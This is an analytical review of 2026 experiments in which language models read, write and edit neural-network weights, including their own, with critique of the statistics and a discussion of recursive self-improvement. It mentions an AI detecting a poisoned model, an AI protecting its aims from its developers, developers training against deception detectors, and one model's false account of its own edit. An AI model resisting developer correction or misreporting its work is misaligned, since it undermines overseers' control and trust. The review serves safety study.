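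Syed also trained weights in random positions. Training 1,398 of them gave a score of only 16.3 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for the same number of weights with steep slopes. Training 139,750 gave 43.4 per cent, nearly as high as with selected weights. So for an edit roughly the size of Astra's, the choice of weights hardly matters if gradient descent sets their values. Because the values were trained rather than random, this experiment is not a control for random search and doesn't show how often random edits would have passed Astra's practice tests.

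The gradient edit works, unexpectedly, by adding nearly constant amounts to the model's activity. Qwen has no separate weights for adding constants, so training used some units in the first three layers whose output is almost the same whatever the text. Many of the selected weights carry these units' signals. If a unit always outputs about 2, raising one of its outgoing weights by 0.1 adds about 0.2 to the model's activity at every token. This explanation came only after training had found the edit. To check it, Syed trained only the weights leaving four of these units, then replaced that edit with three fixed lists of numbers added to the unedited model's activity. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8 per cent with the fixed numbers and 42.7 per cent with the trained edit.

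Astra's edit did better when the model could reason for longer. Syed ran both edits with Takehi and colleagues' settings and counted unfinished answers as incorrect.

| Edit | Answers finished | Finished answers that were right | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Gradient descent, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra's plus a larger gradient edit at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

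With only 4,096 tokens, the gradient edit scored 39.5 per cent and Astra's edit scored 6.7 per cent. The combined edit shows that each contributed something the other lacked. Astra's edit may also transfer better to other tasks. On a test of 164 programming problems, the unedited model finished its reasoning on 61, the model with Astra's edit on 105, and the model with the 139,750-weight gradient edit on 36.

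The fixes act in three places: the first three layers, layers 15 and 19, and the output. As with the factual edits that Hase and colleagues studied, a successful edit is weak evidence that the fault began where the editor changed the weights. The evidence that Astra found something connected with the loops is better, because the 64 units it chose in each layer write 40 to 56 per cent more along u when Qwen is looping than when it finishes.

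### Teaching a task by editing

Editing models with no obvious fault is a better test of whether editing can replace training. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), leading language models edited the weights of weaker models so that those models could perform a task. In most runs, the edits added a signal like the one that appears when a prompt contains examples of the task. This makes permanent what the weaker model can already pick up from a prompt.

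In that study, the six edits that the editors completed in a model with 7 billion weights averaged 89.7 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for LoRA. But the editors used their own knowledge of the tasks. When they relied on just the sixteen examples provided, only the strongest editor scored close to fine-tuning. The edits worked on reworded requests only if the editor knew in advance that the test would include those wordings. The study concludes that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy". The edits are legible in that a person can find the added signal in the weights.

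Language models that edited image networks rarely changed the networks' inner layers. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra changed the final layer in 291 of 292 editing sessions and Claude Opus in 296 of 308. Some edits that corrected a targeted weakness made the network less accurate overall.

### What language models can read in raw weights

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the original reading experiments during a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game that a network played in 12 of 12 attempts. Both did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were using the weights and not just guessing from the prompt.

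But most of the information was in the first layer, whose weights correspond to positions on the game board. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* points out that the original prompt also labelled the inputs with categories such as obstacles and moving objects. A person could see the same layout in a simple heat map. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own design, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action did.

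Kundu trained networks on 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory instead of a board. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, often by recalling published lists of what each byte stores. It got Ms. Pac-Man wrong in all five attempts.

Claude was worse at inferring what data a network had learned from. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts to name the language of three text models, although one had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters. It also guessed handwritten digits in about half of its attempts to identify the training data of image generators that drew circles, squares or triangles. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) cites a similar finding from an audit of small image networks, in which language models relied mainly on arithmetic with the outermost layers and on remembered facts about common datasets, and rarely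 traced signals through the network.

Yet in the same 15 attempts, Claude always found the strongest induction head (a head that copies earlier text) in models with 7.1 million weights. It used a method that interpretability researchers had published, multiplying matrices to see which heads could work together. Size alone therefore doesn't determine what a language model can read. It can find a structure among millions of weights if researchers have already worked out what that structure looks like, yet fail on a network with 1,476 weights if the task leaves no familiar pattern. In Kundu's tests on networks of that size, Claude mostly named whichever standard task had the same number of inputs and outputs.

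The results are promising but limited for checking models before release. Goworek and colleagues had Astra look for a poisoned small language model, meaning one trained to misbehave in certain circumstances. Astra picked it out in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoning happened during the original training, and in 7 of 10 when it happened in later training. Astra never identified the trigger or described the bad behaviour.

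### Writing weights as a program

Astra can also write a small game-playing network from scratch. In the original study, by Takehi and colleagues, its network for the game Breakout scored 517. In three later attempts by Goworek and colleagues, its networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Takehi and colleagues compared their network with one trained by reinforcement learning, which scored only 25, but this was probably a weak comparison, since another team reported 679 with careful tuning.

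In its original Breakout network, Astra effectively wrote a program in the form of weights. The network uses 815 of its 20,486 weights, and the rest are zero. Many of the 815 are so large that the units act as on/off switches. A few units predict where the ball will land, and the others move the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude and Astra to translate one of the networks back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

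This works less well for tasks that people can't easily reduce to rules. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Its networks averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82.0 per cent, and training a network of the same size gave 96.7 per cent.

Claude's repairs of small control networks were similar. Kundu asked it to fix one network that never got a car up a hill and another that left a spacecraft hovering. All ten of its repairs added a standard textbook method to the network, and nine switched off the trained units altogether. The repaired car network succeeded in at least 99.9 per cent of its test runs. But Claude had replaced what the network learned instead of improving it, and there is no textbook method for most of what a large language model does.

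These abilities are new, and their limits may change quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed when Goworek and colleagues asked it to read weights. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could read the small networks well and write a Breakout program that scored 580, but the networks it wrote scored about 31. Two months later, Astra could write networks that scored half to two thirds as much as its own programs.

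## November 2026: language models edit their own weights

Takehi and colleagues reported that one model could edit another and left self-editing for future work. Three preprints on self-editing appeared the same month. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, tools for changing its own weights. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, ran a similar experiment on the newer Qwen3.8-27B and let each edited model write the next edit. *Self-WSP* describes a study of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model whose endless reasoning Astra had repaired. None of these systems uses gradients, unlike Zweiger and colleagues' SEAL, in which a model writes training data and fine-tuning changes the weights.

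| | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and Li | *Self-WSP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 27 billion | 27 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Model that writes each edit | The original | The latest edited model | The latest edited model |
| What decides whether to keep an edit | The model, after a test | A program, by score | A program, by score |
| Best result on unseen problems | 57.2% to 63.8% | 76.3% to 77.75% | 11.8% to 62.2% |

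The three studies used different mathematics problems, so the scores are not comparable across columns.

### An edit that lets more answers finish

In each of Fan and colleagues' sessions, the model received its graded answers to 256 practice problems. It could run code on its weights up to 200 times and run the network up to 20 times, on many problems at a time. Its main tool was a paired test, in which it answered the same problems with and without its edit, using the same random seeds. The software blocked any edit to the final normalization step or the output layer, which ruled out the kind of repair Claude had made to the smaller Qwen model.

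In the main experiment, a program also tested the model's chosen edit on 256 reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three of the eight sessions, found no edit worth keeping in another three, and withdrew its edit after the reserved test in the other two. The researchers tested the submitted edits on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens.

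| Session | Edit | Accuracy | Change (95% interval) | Unfinished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 57.2% | – | 33.6% |
| 1 | Raise the time-step bias by 3 in 7 layers | 57.8% | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) | – |
| 2 | Reverse one direction in the last layer | 61.3% | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) | 28.8% |
| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 63.8% | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) | 26.1% |

The time-step bias affects how quickly a linear-attention layer forgets. The layer stores earlier text in a fixed-size memory, which fades as new text arrives. A layer that retains 99 per cent of its memory from one token to the next has about 37 per cent left after 100 tokens, while one that retains 98.5 per cent has only 22 per cent left. The edit in session 8 added the same number to every time-step bias in the model's 48 linear-attention layers, which made them all forget faster.

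The gain came almost entirely from finishing more answers. Without an edit, 66.4 per cent of answers finished and 57.2 per cent were right, so 86 per cent of the finished answers were right. The same calculation gives 86 per cent for sessions 2 and 8. The edits therefore did not make finished answers more reliable, though keeping the rate steady has some value because the extra answers were probably to harder problems. A higher token limit might have recovered some of the same answers, using more computation.

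Each of the eight sessions began from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues write that the model's accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, which wrongly makes the edits sound cumulative. Three sessions produced a submitted edit, and three unrelated results would be in ascending order by chance one time in six. If the other five sessions count as zero, the average gain was about 1.4 points per session.

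### What the larger model did better

The 2-billion, 4-billion and 9-billion-weight versions of Qwen3.5 all failed the same task. Nine in ten of the 2-billion model's attempts to run code ended in an error, and it wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights and ran 17 paired tests. The original solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems in each test and the edited version solved none, yet the model kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any damage. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

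The 27-billion-parameter model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, and dropped edits that did badly in its tests. Fan and colleagues conclude that a larger model size improved the experiments around the edit more than the edit itself.

They also say that the ability emerges with scale, but their comparison of model sizes is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. Each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. In a session with the same limit of 16,384 tokens, the 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit. It first succeeded when the researchers cut practice answers to 4,096 tokens, which made each test much faster. They did not try this with the smaller models. That first success raised held-out accuracy only from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

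### A small model with a program to run its experiments

If good experiments matter more than good edits, a much weaker model might succeed when a program runs the experiments for it. The *Self-WSP* researchers arranged this for Qwen3.5-0.8B:

1. The program lists 318 groups of weights and reports how the model is doing on practice questions. The model picks one or two groups.
2. The program shows some of the weights in those groups, along with statistics such as their average.
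3. The model chooses a block of weights and an operation, such as multiplying them by a number, and gives a reason.
4. The program applies the edit to a copy and tests it on two batches of practice questions. It keeps the edit if the copy gets more answers right overall and does no worse on either batch.
5. The edited model then answers the questions and proposes the next edit.

The best model's score rose from 11.8 to 62.2 per cent on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and another model's score rose from 7.0 to 32.2 per cent on the harder MATH-500. These models were among the best three of 12 runs, which had started from selected models. The researchers chose six runs per test in advance to give a fairer picture, and these gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

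Nearly all the answers that the edits corrected were ones the original model had never finished, so these gains came from fixing the same fault that Astra and Claude had found.

The model showed little understanding of what it was changing. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69 per cent were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole group of weights, which the instructions forbade. The program kept 12 per cent of the valid ones. The model's full explanation for one kept edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from its answer to a practice question.

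For the edit that scored 61.0 per cent, the model read two groups of weights in the first layer, the second of which had an average of −1.979. It multiplied part of the first group by −1.979 and added −1.979 to every number in the second. It wrote that someone had multiplied the weights by this number by mistake and that it was undoing the error. Undoing a multiplication requires division, so the edit did the opposite of what the model described.

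The position of the edit also depended heavily on the order in which the researchers presented the weights. When the program listed the groups in random order, 2.9 per cent of valid edits were in the first layer. When it listed them by layer, 62 per cent were. The list by layer also sorted each layer's groups alphabetically, which put a group called A_log second in the first layer. All 15 of the best models from that version had changed that group, while none of the nine best models from the shuffled version had.

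A_log sets the logarithm of the rate at which a layer forgets, so adding −1.979 cuts that rate to about 14 per cent of what it was. Most of the successful A_log edits slowed forgetting in the first layer, whereas the 27-billion-parameter model gained most when all its linear-attention layers forgot faster. The two models differ in size and the edits in location, so each change could have helped for a different reason. But it also seems possible that many different disturbances to a layer's memory can interrupt unproductive reasoning.

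### Random edits under the same rules

*Self-WSP* tested this possibility with a random-search control, which chose the weights, operations and numbers at random, but ran it only with the shuffled list.

| Proposals | Best GSM8K score | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | 31.9% | 17.3% |
| Random, with the same number of edits | 32.8% | No improvement |
| Random, with about 70% more edits | – | 13.6% |

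On GSM8K, the model's proposals were therefore no better than chance. On MATH-500 they were better, though the model's explanations give no reason to think this came from understanding the weights. Scores were much higher with the ordered list, but that test had no random control, and a random sampler that also favoured the first layer might do just as well.

Most random edits do nothing useful on their own. The researchers applied 352 of them separately and compared each result with the variation in the unedited model's score. On GSM8K, 24 edits scored above the normal range, slightly more than the 18 or so expected by chance, while 78 scored below it. Yet the best edit, which multiplied 4,096 weights by −2, scored 22.3 per cent on the full test. A simpler edit that Astra had proposed, setting 256 columns of one matrix to zero, scored 22.0 per cent.

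Astra's stronger edit, which used a direction measured from the model's activity, scored 66.9 per cent on GSM8K and 49.5 per cent on MATH-500 in the same evaluation. It beat the best self-edited models by a modest margin on GSM8K, the easier test, and by a large one on MATH-500. This suggests that on the harder test, measuring the fault was more useful than searching for a random change to the weights that happened to help.

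Other work also suggests that some Qwen models can improve at mathematics without much useful information. Syed cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The proposed explanation is that training amplified behaviour the model had already learned. Edits that stop repetition may do something similar.

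### Repairing a damaged copy

The clearest diagnosis in these studies is of a fault the researchers created themselves. Fan and colleagues took a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model and overwrote eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of 200 held-out problems, while the original solved 58.5 per cent. The undamaged model then tried to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupted.

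The model first identified the earliest layers as the likely source of the damage and tried several edits that failed. For each output matrix it examined, it then divided the largest weight by the median weight size. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for the others. The model limited every weight in the damaged matrix to 15 times the median. The largest weight in the damaged rows fell from 10.1 to 0.108, close to the original maximum of 0.071.

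This repair alone restored accuracy to 55.0 per cent. However, the model also applied the limit to 19 undamaged matrices, and the complete edit restored it to only 33.0 per cent. The model had identified the cause of the damage but not its extent. Although the complete edit was found using text problems, it still raised accuracy on six image tests from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the original model.

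The model could diagnose the fault without knowing what the matrix computes. The repaired rows did not resemble the original ones, so the model had removed a harmful signal without restoring the lost information. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because the random numbers were 200 times as spread out as the matrix's normal weights. At 60 times the normal spread, the copy still answered easy problems nearly as well as the original. Faults left by ordinary training are unlikely to stand out so clearly. Even so, the smaller models failed to repair their own damaged copies under the same limits, which is better evidence that size matters than the other comparison.

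### How much of the 27-billion model's gain came from diagnosis

In session 2, the model measured the direction in which its activity differed between finished and unfinished answers, then reversed the last layer's output along that direction. This resembles Astra's method and probably involved some diagnosis. Session 8 is harder to classify. The model explained that faster forgetting would stop its long reasoning from getting stuck. This hypothesis is sensible, but the edit's success does not confirm it.

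The sessions also look partly like a search over forgetting rates. Five edits reached the reserved test, and four of them changed how quickly linear-attention layers forget. One edit raised the logarithm of the forgetting rate in one layer, and another lowered it in nine. Each gained only 0.2 points on the reserved problems. The same kind of adjustment gained 0.5 points on held-out problems in session 1 and 6.6 in session 8, so the idea of changing the forgetting rate was much less informative than the tests that showed where to change it and by how much.

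Fan and colleagues report no comparison with random edits, but studies of the smaller Qwen model offer some guidance. In one session from *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, the unedited model solved 6 of 48 problems. An edit along a measured direction raised this to 20, while an equally large edit along a random direction raised it to 10. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) shuffled the individual changes within Astra's edit, keeping their sizes the same, and found that the gain depended on their arrangement.

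Both results suggest that a measured direction contains useful information. But comparing one reasoned edit with one random edit is a lenient test, since the reasoned edit had already survived a series of trials. To find out how much diagnosis contributed to session 8, someone would have to test random changes to the same few settings in an equal number of trials.

### Five generations of edits

Zhang and Li tested directly whether a model could keep improving itself. Each generation of their system, SelfWrite, has four stages:

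1. **Observe.** The current model answers 500 new problems four times each. It can read its reasoning and measure its internal activity on right and wrong answers.
2. **Write.** In eight separate sessions, the model writes programs that each build a low-rank edit. The instructions suggest finding the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones and weakening it.
3. **Select.** Another program scores all eight edits on a fixed set of 500 problems that the model never sees.
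4. **Merge.** The program adds the best edit to the weights if it improves the score. The edited model then begins the next generation.

Accuracy on the selection set rose from 73.95 to 76.45 per cent over five generations, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. On a separate test set of 500 problems, it rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent. Zhang and Li say that every later generation found a further improvement, but their results show none in the fifth.

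The test gain of 1.45 points amounts to 29 more right answers out of 2,000. The preprint gives no confidence interval, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how much the score varies by chance. The original model solved 413 of the test problems at least once in four attempts, and 126 of its 1,652 answers to those problems were wrong. The standard deviation of its score from one set of attempts to another would be about 0.6 points if each wrong answer belonged to a different problem, and about 0.3 points if the wrong answers were concentrated in as few problems as possible.

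The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 points, so chance alone could easily produce a difference as large as 0.9 to 1.6 points. This estimate excludes variation due to the choice of problems. Fan and colleagues' intervals include that variation and extend about 1.4 to 1.7 points in each direction, for a similar number of problems with twice as many answers. The 1.45-point gain may be real, but it does not clearly exceed sampling noise.

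Choosing the best of eight edits also inflates the gains on the selection set. The highest of eight random draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If all eight edits were useless and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points, the best would still appear to gain about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Only the first generation's gain was clearly larger than this.

Up to 40 edits were compared on the same selection set of 500 problems. The highest of 40 random draws is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so chance alone would produce an apparent gain of about 0.7 to 1.3 points. Subtracting this from the total gain of 2.50 points leaves 1.2 to 1.8, which includes the gain on the test set. The selection-set total therefore probably overstates the improvement, and the test result is the better estimate.

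It is unclear how much of that improvement came from diagnosis. The preprint includes an illustrative program but not the edits that SelfWrite accepted, and it has no random control. It also does not report whether the edited model finished more of its answers.

### Whether any model became better at editing

A model could improve at mathematics over several rounds without becoming a better editor. Researchers can test for this by freezing the editor, so that the original model keeps writing the edits while only the model answering the questions changes. If the edited model finds better edits than the frozen one under the same conditions, its improvement has carried over to editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine passed this kind of test for changes to an agent's code.

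Fan and colleagues' results cannot answer this question, because the original model wrote every edit. Zhang and Li let the edited model take over the editing, but they report no comparison with an editor whose weights stayed frozen. Their later editors could also read earlier programs and scores, so a good later edit might have come from that information rather than from better weights. The gains shrank, so they show no sign of acceleration.

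*Self-WSP* does include the comparison, using the shuffled list, and the frozen editor did about as well on average. Further rounds brought little improvement in ordinary runs. Three MATH-500 runs, chosen in advance, continued for eight rounds from models that had already improved. One gained three points, one ended where it began and one fell from 28.4 to 23.4 per cent. Across all 12 such runs, the edits the program kept made no difference on average to accuracy on separate validation questions.

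The design of that experiment made success unlikely because the model answered questions with its thinking mode on but proposed edits with it off. An edit that stopped endless thinking could therefore do little to improve later edits. Zhang and Li's model used thinking mode for both tasks, so better reasoning could lead to better edits. Their experiment, with the addition of a frozen editor that had access to the same records, would be a much stronger test of whether self-editing compounds.

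## Whether readable weights would make self-improvement faster

A network's weights are readable if a person or an AI system can explain what each part of the network does and predict the effect of changing it. The self-editing models of November 2026 could read very little of the weights they were changing, so their small gains are a poor guide to what editing readable weights could do. Several writers expect an AI with readable weights to improve very quickly because it could skip training, but others doubt that reading the weights would be enough.

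### Short loops and small repairs

Lermen builds on Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of an AI that rewrites its own algorithms. He compares it to merging the human mind with the evolution that produced it. An AI that found its working memory too small would enlarge it, then use the larger memory to look for its next fault, with no training run between improvements. Lermen thinks current systems have no special insight into their own workings, but he expects this kind of self-improvement eventually, perhaps after automated researchers discover more interpretable architectures.

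A reply to Lermen's post distinguishes introspective from extrospective self-improvement. In the introspective kind, an AI observes, understands and modifies its own thinking. In the extrospective kind, AI systems do the research that people do now, such as reading papers, writing code and running experiments, and the system doing the research is separate from the one it changes.

These terms don't quite match the editing and successor routes. When Astra repaired Qwen, it directly edited another model's weights. Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights, but by running code and comparing test scores, much as an outside researcher would. The reply's author expected the distinction to become less clear.

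Editing might also suit AI labour, because AI systems are good at simple, repetitive work and much worse at making big conceptual advances. If their weights were readable, they could examine millions of tiny circuits and adjust each one. A thousand copies that each checked 100 circuits a day would get through a million in ten days.

Readable weights would help most with repairs too small to measure. With 490 problems, Fan and colleagues could measure a gain to within about 1.5 points. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so measuring a gain to within 0.1 points would take 225 times as many, or about 110,000. A hundred repairs worth 0.1 points each might add up to 10 points, but testing them one by one would be very slow, and testing them together would not show which ones did harm. An editor that understood the weights well enough to trust each repair could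 skip most of this testing.

A 2023 forum post, *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, describes an AI that understands its network well enough to write down the algorithms inside it and replace parts of the network with ordinary code. The AI could then improve that code with "pen and paper", without the supercomputer used to train the network. The author thought a capable AI might need a couple of years of research to reach this point. The author also lists the scenario's assumptions, and is least confident that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently enough, because chips already multiply matrices very well.

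The experiments of November 2026 support only a small part of this scenario. Astra and Claude turned a Breakout network back into Python, but a language model had written that network. Astra's networks did poorly at recognizing handwritten digits, a task that is hard to reduce to rules. A commenter on the post pointed out that replacing a network with fixed code gives up an efficient way to keep learning.

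### Why direct changes have achieved little so far

One sceptic, replying to Lermen, notes that AI currently advances through more compute, human research and experiments, and asks why direct modification should be more effective in future.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways interpretability could make AI more capable. It could lead directly to a better design, give someone the idea for one, or help developers test changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable, but they knew of two papers on more capable models that cited the discovery of induction heads as a core motivation. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a discussion of the H3 architecture, wrote that researchers had also credited interpretability with other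 advances, but knew of none that had contributed to leading models.

Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability was too far behind the leading models to be useful, and that better tools would help both safety and capability. One researcher they consulted thought solving alignment would probably require enough understanding to write a program roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, without numerical optimization. He expected that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because people had found current architectures mostly by "not-very-educated guesswork". Nobody is close to that standard, so the results so far are weak evidence about what readable weights would make possible.

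A trained network may not divide into parts that an editor can improve separately. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), thought the first AI with general intelligence might have a mind so complex and "kludgy" that it could do catastrophic harm before it could work out how to improve itself. They also thought it plausible that studying its own architecture would give such an AI a big boost.

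Because skills share weights, editing would be difficult even for an editor that could read every weight. Suppose that changing one weight raises a model's arithmetic score by 1 point and lowers its scores on two other skills by 0.6 points each. The change does more harm than good unless the editor also adjusts other weights to compensate. Gradient descent accounts for these trade-offs automatically, because each step adjusts every weight using examples that cover many skills. An editor could calculate the same trade-offs, but it would be doing much the same work as training.

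Editing weights also can't supply knowledge that neither the network nor the editor has. For example, it won't reveal how a programming language changed after the model's training ended. New facts like these have to come from documents, experiments or people. Test scores add little information. If a test determines only whether to keep an edit, it provides at most one bit, so 1,000 tests provide at most 125 bytes, about as much as a sentence of text.

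Readable weights might still help a model use new information more efficiently, much as MEMIT can insert thousands of supplied facts at once. Some skills can also improve without new facts, as R1-Zero's mathematical skill did.

### What skipping training would save

Suppose a developer spends 270 days on research and 90 days on training for each new model. The table shows how much faster the cycle would be if editing replaced training. The last column gives the share of a new model's usual improvement that each round of editing would have to achieve to keep up with training.

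| | Research | Training | Full cycle | Speed-up from skipping training | Improvement needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 270 days | 90 days | 360 days | 1.33× | 75% |
| Research ten times faster | 27 days | 90 days | 117 days | 4.3× | 23% |
| Research and training ten times faster | 27 days | 9 days | 36 days | 1.33× | 75% |

At first, skipping training helps only a little because research takes up most of the cycle. Once research is ten times faster, training takes up most of the cycle, so skipping it helps much more. The benefit keeps growing as research speeds up further, since a developer who has to finish 90 days of training before the next round of research can complete only about four cycles a year.

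The last row shows how much the advantage of editing depends on training staying slow. In Davidson's model, a laboratory uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, which would reduce that advantage. Continuing research on the next model during training would also reduce it. A new model would then arrive every 270 days at first, even if the developer skipped training. After research sped up, training would limit the developer to one model every 90 days, and skipping it would make the cycle 3.3 times as fast.

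The gain needed from an edit depends on how much a new model would improve on the last. If each new model scores 20 points higher on some test, and research is ten times faster, a 27-day round of editing must add more than 4.6 points to beat training. Fan and colleagues' best edit added 6.6 points, which would be enough if similar edits kept coming. But almost all of that gain came from letting the model finish more answers. If the model had finished every answer, and finished answers had stayed as accurate, it would have gained about 29 points in total, equivalent to only about four edits of that size.

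Rounds of editing could also be much shorter than 27 days, because testing an edit takes only forward passes, while testing a change to a recipe usually takes a training run. At one round a day, an editor could complete 117 rounds in the time it takes to produce one successor, so each round would need to add only about 0.17 points to keep pace. Zhang and Li's system averaged 0.29 points per generation on its test set, but that gain may be partly chance, and further rounds brought little improvement in *Self-WSP*. Very small edits could make editing faster than training only if the editor kept finding useful ones for a hundred rounds or more, which no experiment has shown.

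Edits would save much less time if the laboratory still had to train each successor. Suppose an edit makes an AI 10 per cent faster at research. The 27 days of research fall to about 24.5, but training still takes 90 days, so the full cycle becomes only 2 per cent shorter.

### Using interpretability to guide training

Developers can also use what they learn from a network to choose better data, rewards or architectures, and let gradient descent set the weights. As long as research is slow, this could save more time than editing the weights. In the example, if a better understanding of the last model's faults cut research time by a third, it would save 90 days, as much as skipping training altogether. Cutting research time in half would make the cycle 1.6 times as fast.

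Once research is ten times faster, halving the remaining research time shortens the cycle only from 117 days to 103.5. Interpretability would therefore help ordinary training most in the early stages of automation. Editing weights would be most advantageous later, if training had not become much shorter by then.

Hobbhahn and Chan explain one way readable weights could save research time. If a developer could reliably detect whether a network had learned a particular concept, or find the circuit responsible for a behaviour, it could adjust fine-tuning sooner instead of waiting for the results of broader tests. This information should become more valuable as larger models make trial and error more expensive.

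*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention mechanisms, including attention sinks, with many fundamental improvements. It acknowledges that these analyses may be informal and rely partly on intuition and trial and error. Interpretability therefore has a better record of guiding training if the term covers informal study of a network's activity as well as detailed explanations of its circuits.

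The results of 2025 and 2026 are promising, though none shows much faster progress. Gurnee and colleagues provide the best evidence that interpretability can suggest useful training data. They trained a model on ethical reflection, but they were not trying to make it more capable.

Qwen's endless reasoning allows a more direct comparison of editing and training, because Astra's edit and Syed's trained edits repaired it in different ways. Combining the two kinds of edit worked better than Astra's edit alone, so a developer who wants the best model has little reason to choose only one.

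Using interpretability in training could make it less reliable as a safety check. Nanda, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, was interested in using interpretability to improve training from human feedback. He thought this could easily improve both capability and alignment, but might also break the interpretability methods and make failures more subtle. Hobbhahn and Chan, like Amodei, worry about developers training models against tools for detecting deception.

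### Whether researchers should publish what they find

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) encouraged researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He didn't think interpretability was close to such insights at the time, and he thought secrecy would hinder the field's growth. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to make a strategic difference to safety, it would produce serious capability gains first.

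One commenter replied that this underestimates the harm of secrecy. The commenter argued that interpretability consists largely of tools, which improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for widely available tools for looking inside models.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers would first share work with high potential to improve capabilities among a few trusted people, and publish low-risk work widely. Another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little risk, but a basic insight into how networks work could change how developers build them. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to account for most of the benefit and harm. For instance, a breakthrough in understanding superposition might reduce the compute that transformers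 need by a factor of ten. That would speed up the successor route without any AI editing its own weights.

### What each route means for pace and for an AI's aims

Readable weights may not be necessary for very rapid progress. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automated research could produce such progress through ordinary training. Lermen cites estimates that computing capacity doubles every 7 months and that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months. At those rates, effective compute doubles about every 3.7 months (1/(1/7 + 1/8)), even before automation speeds up research. Lermen allows that slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware or diminishing returns might prevent explosive growth. Readable weights could help with slow experiments and perhaps reduce the amount of data needed, but they would not increase the supply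 of chips.

The two routes also differ in how easily an AI could keep its aims unchanged. In his earlier post, Lermen suggests that an AI with readable weights would probably know how they encode its preferences, so it could improve other parts of itself without changing them. An AI that trains a successor has to solve the alignment problem again each time. The successor might also learn to exploit flaws in a training environment that its less capable predecessor designed. Aims could therefore drift further from the original with each generation.

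However, each edit would have to be safer than a training run, because edits would be more frequent. Suppose training a successor takes 117 days and has a 95 per cent chance of preserving its predecessor's aims. If an edit takes 27 days, it needs a 98.8 per cent chance of preserving them to carry the same risk over time. A daily edit needs a 99.96 per cent chance.

Stable aims are good for people only if the aims themselves are good. An AI that could protect its aims from accidental changes might also protect them from its developers. Readable weights would also remove the obstacle that Salib thinks would make an AI hesitate to improve itself. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* therefore calls for laboratories to prevent AI systems from examining their own weights.

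Supervision would be difficult on both routes. On the successor route, AI researchers leave records that people can inspect, but there are too many to read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read. An edit to the weights can be much smaller. In one repair of Qwen, Claude changed 6,144 weights. If people could read the weights, they could check such an edit before anyone used it. If only the AI could read them, people would have to rely on its explanation and on tests of the edited model.
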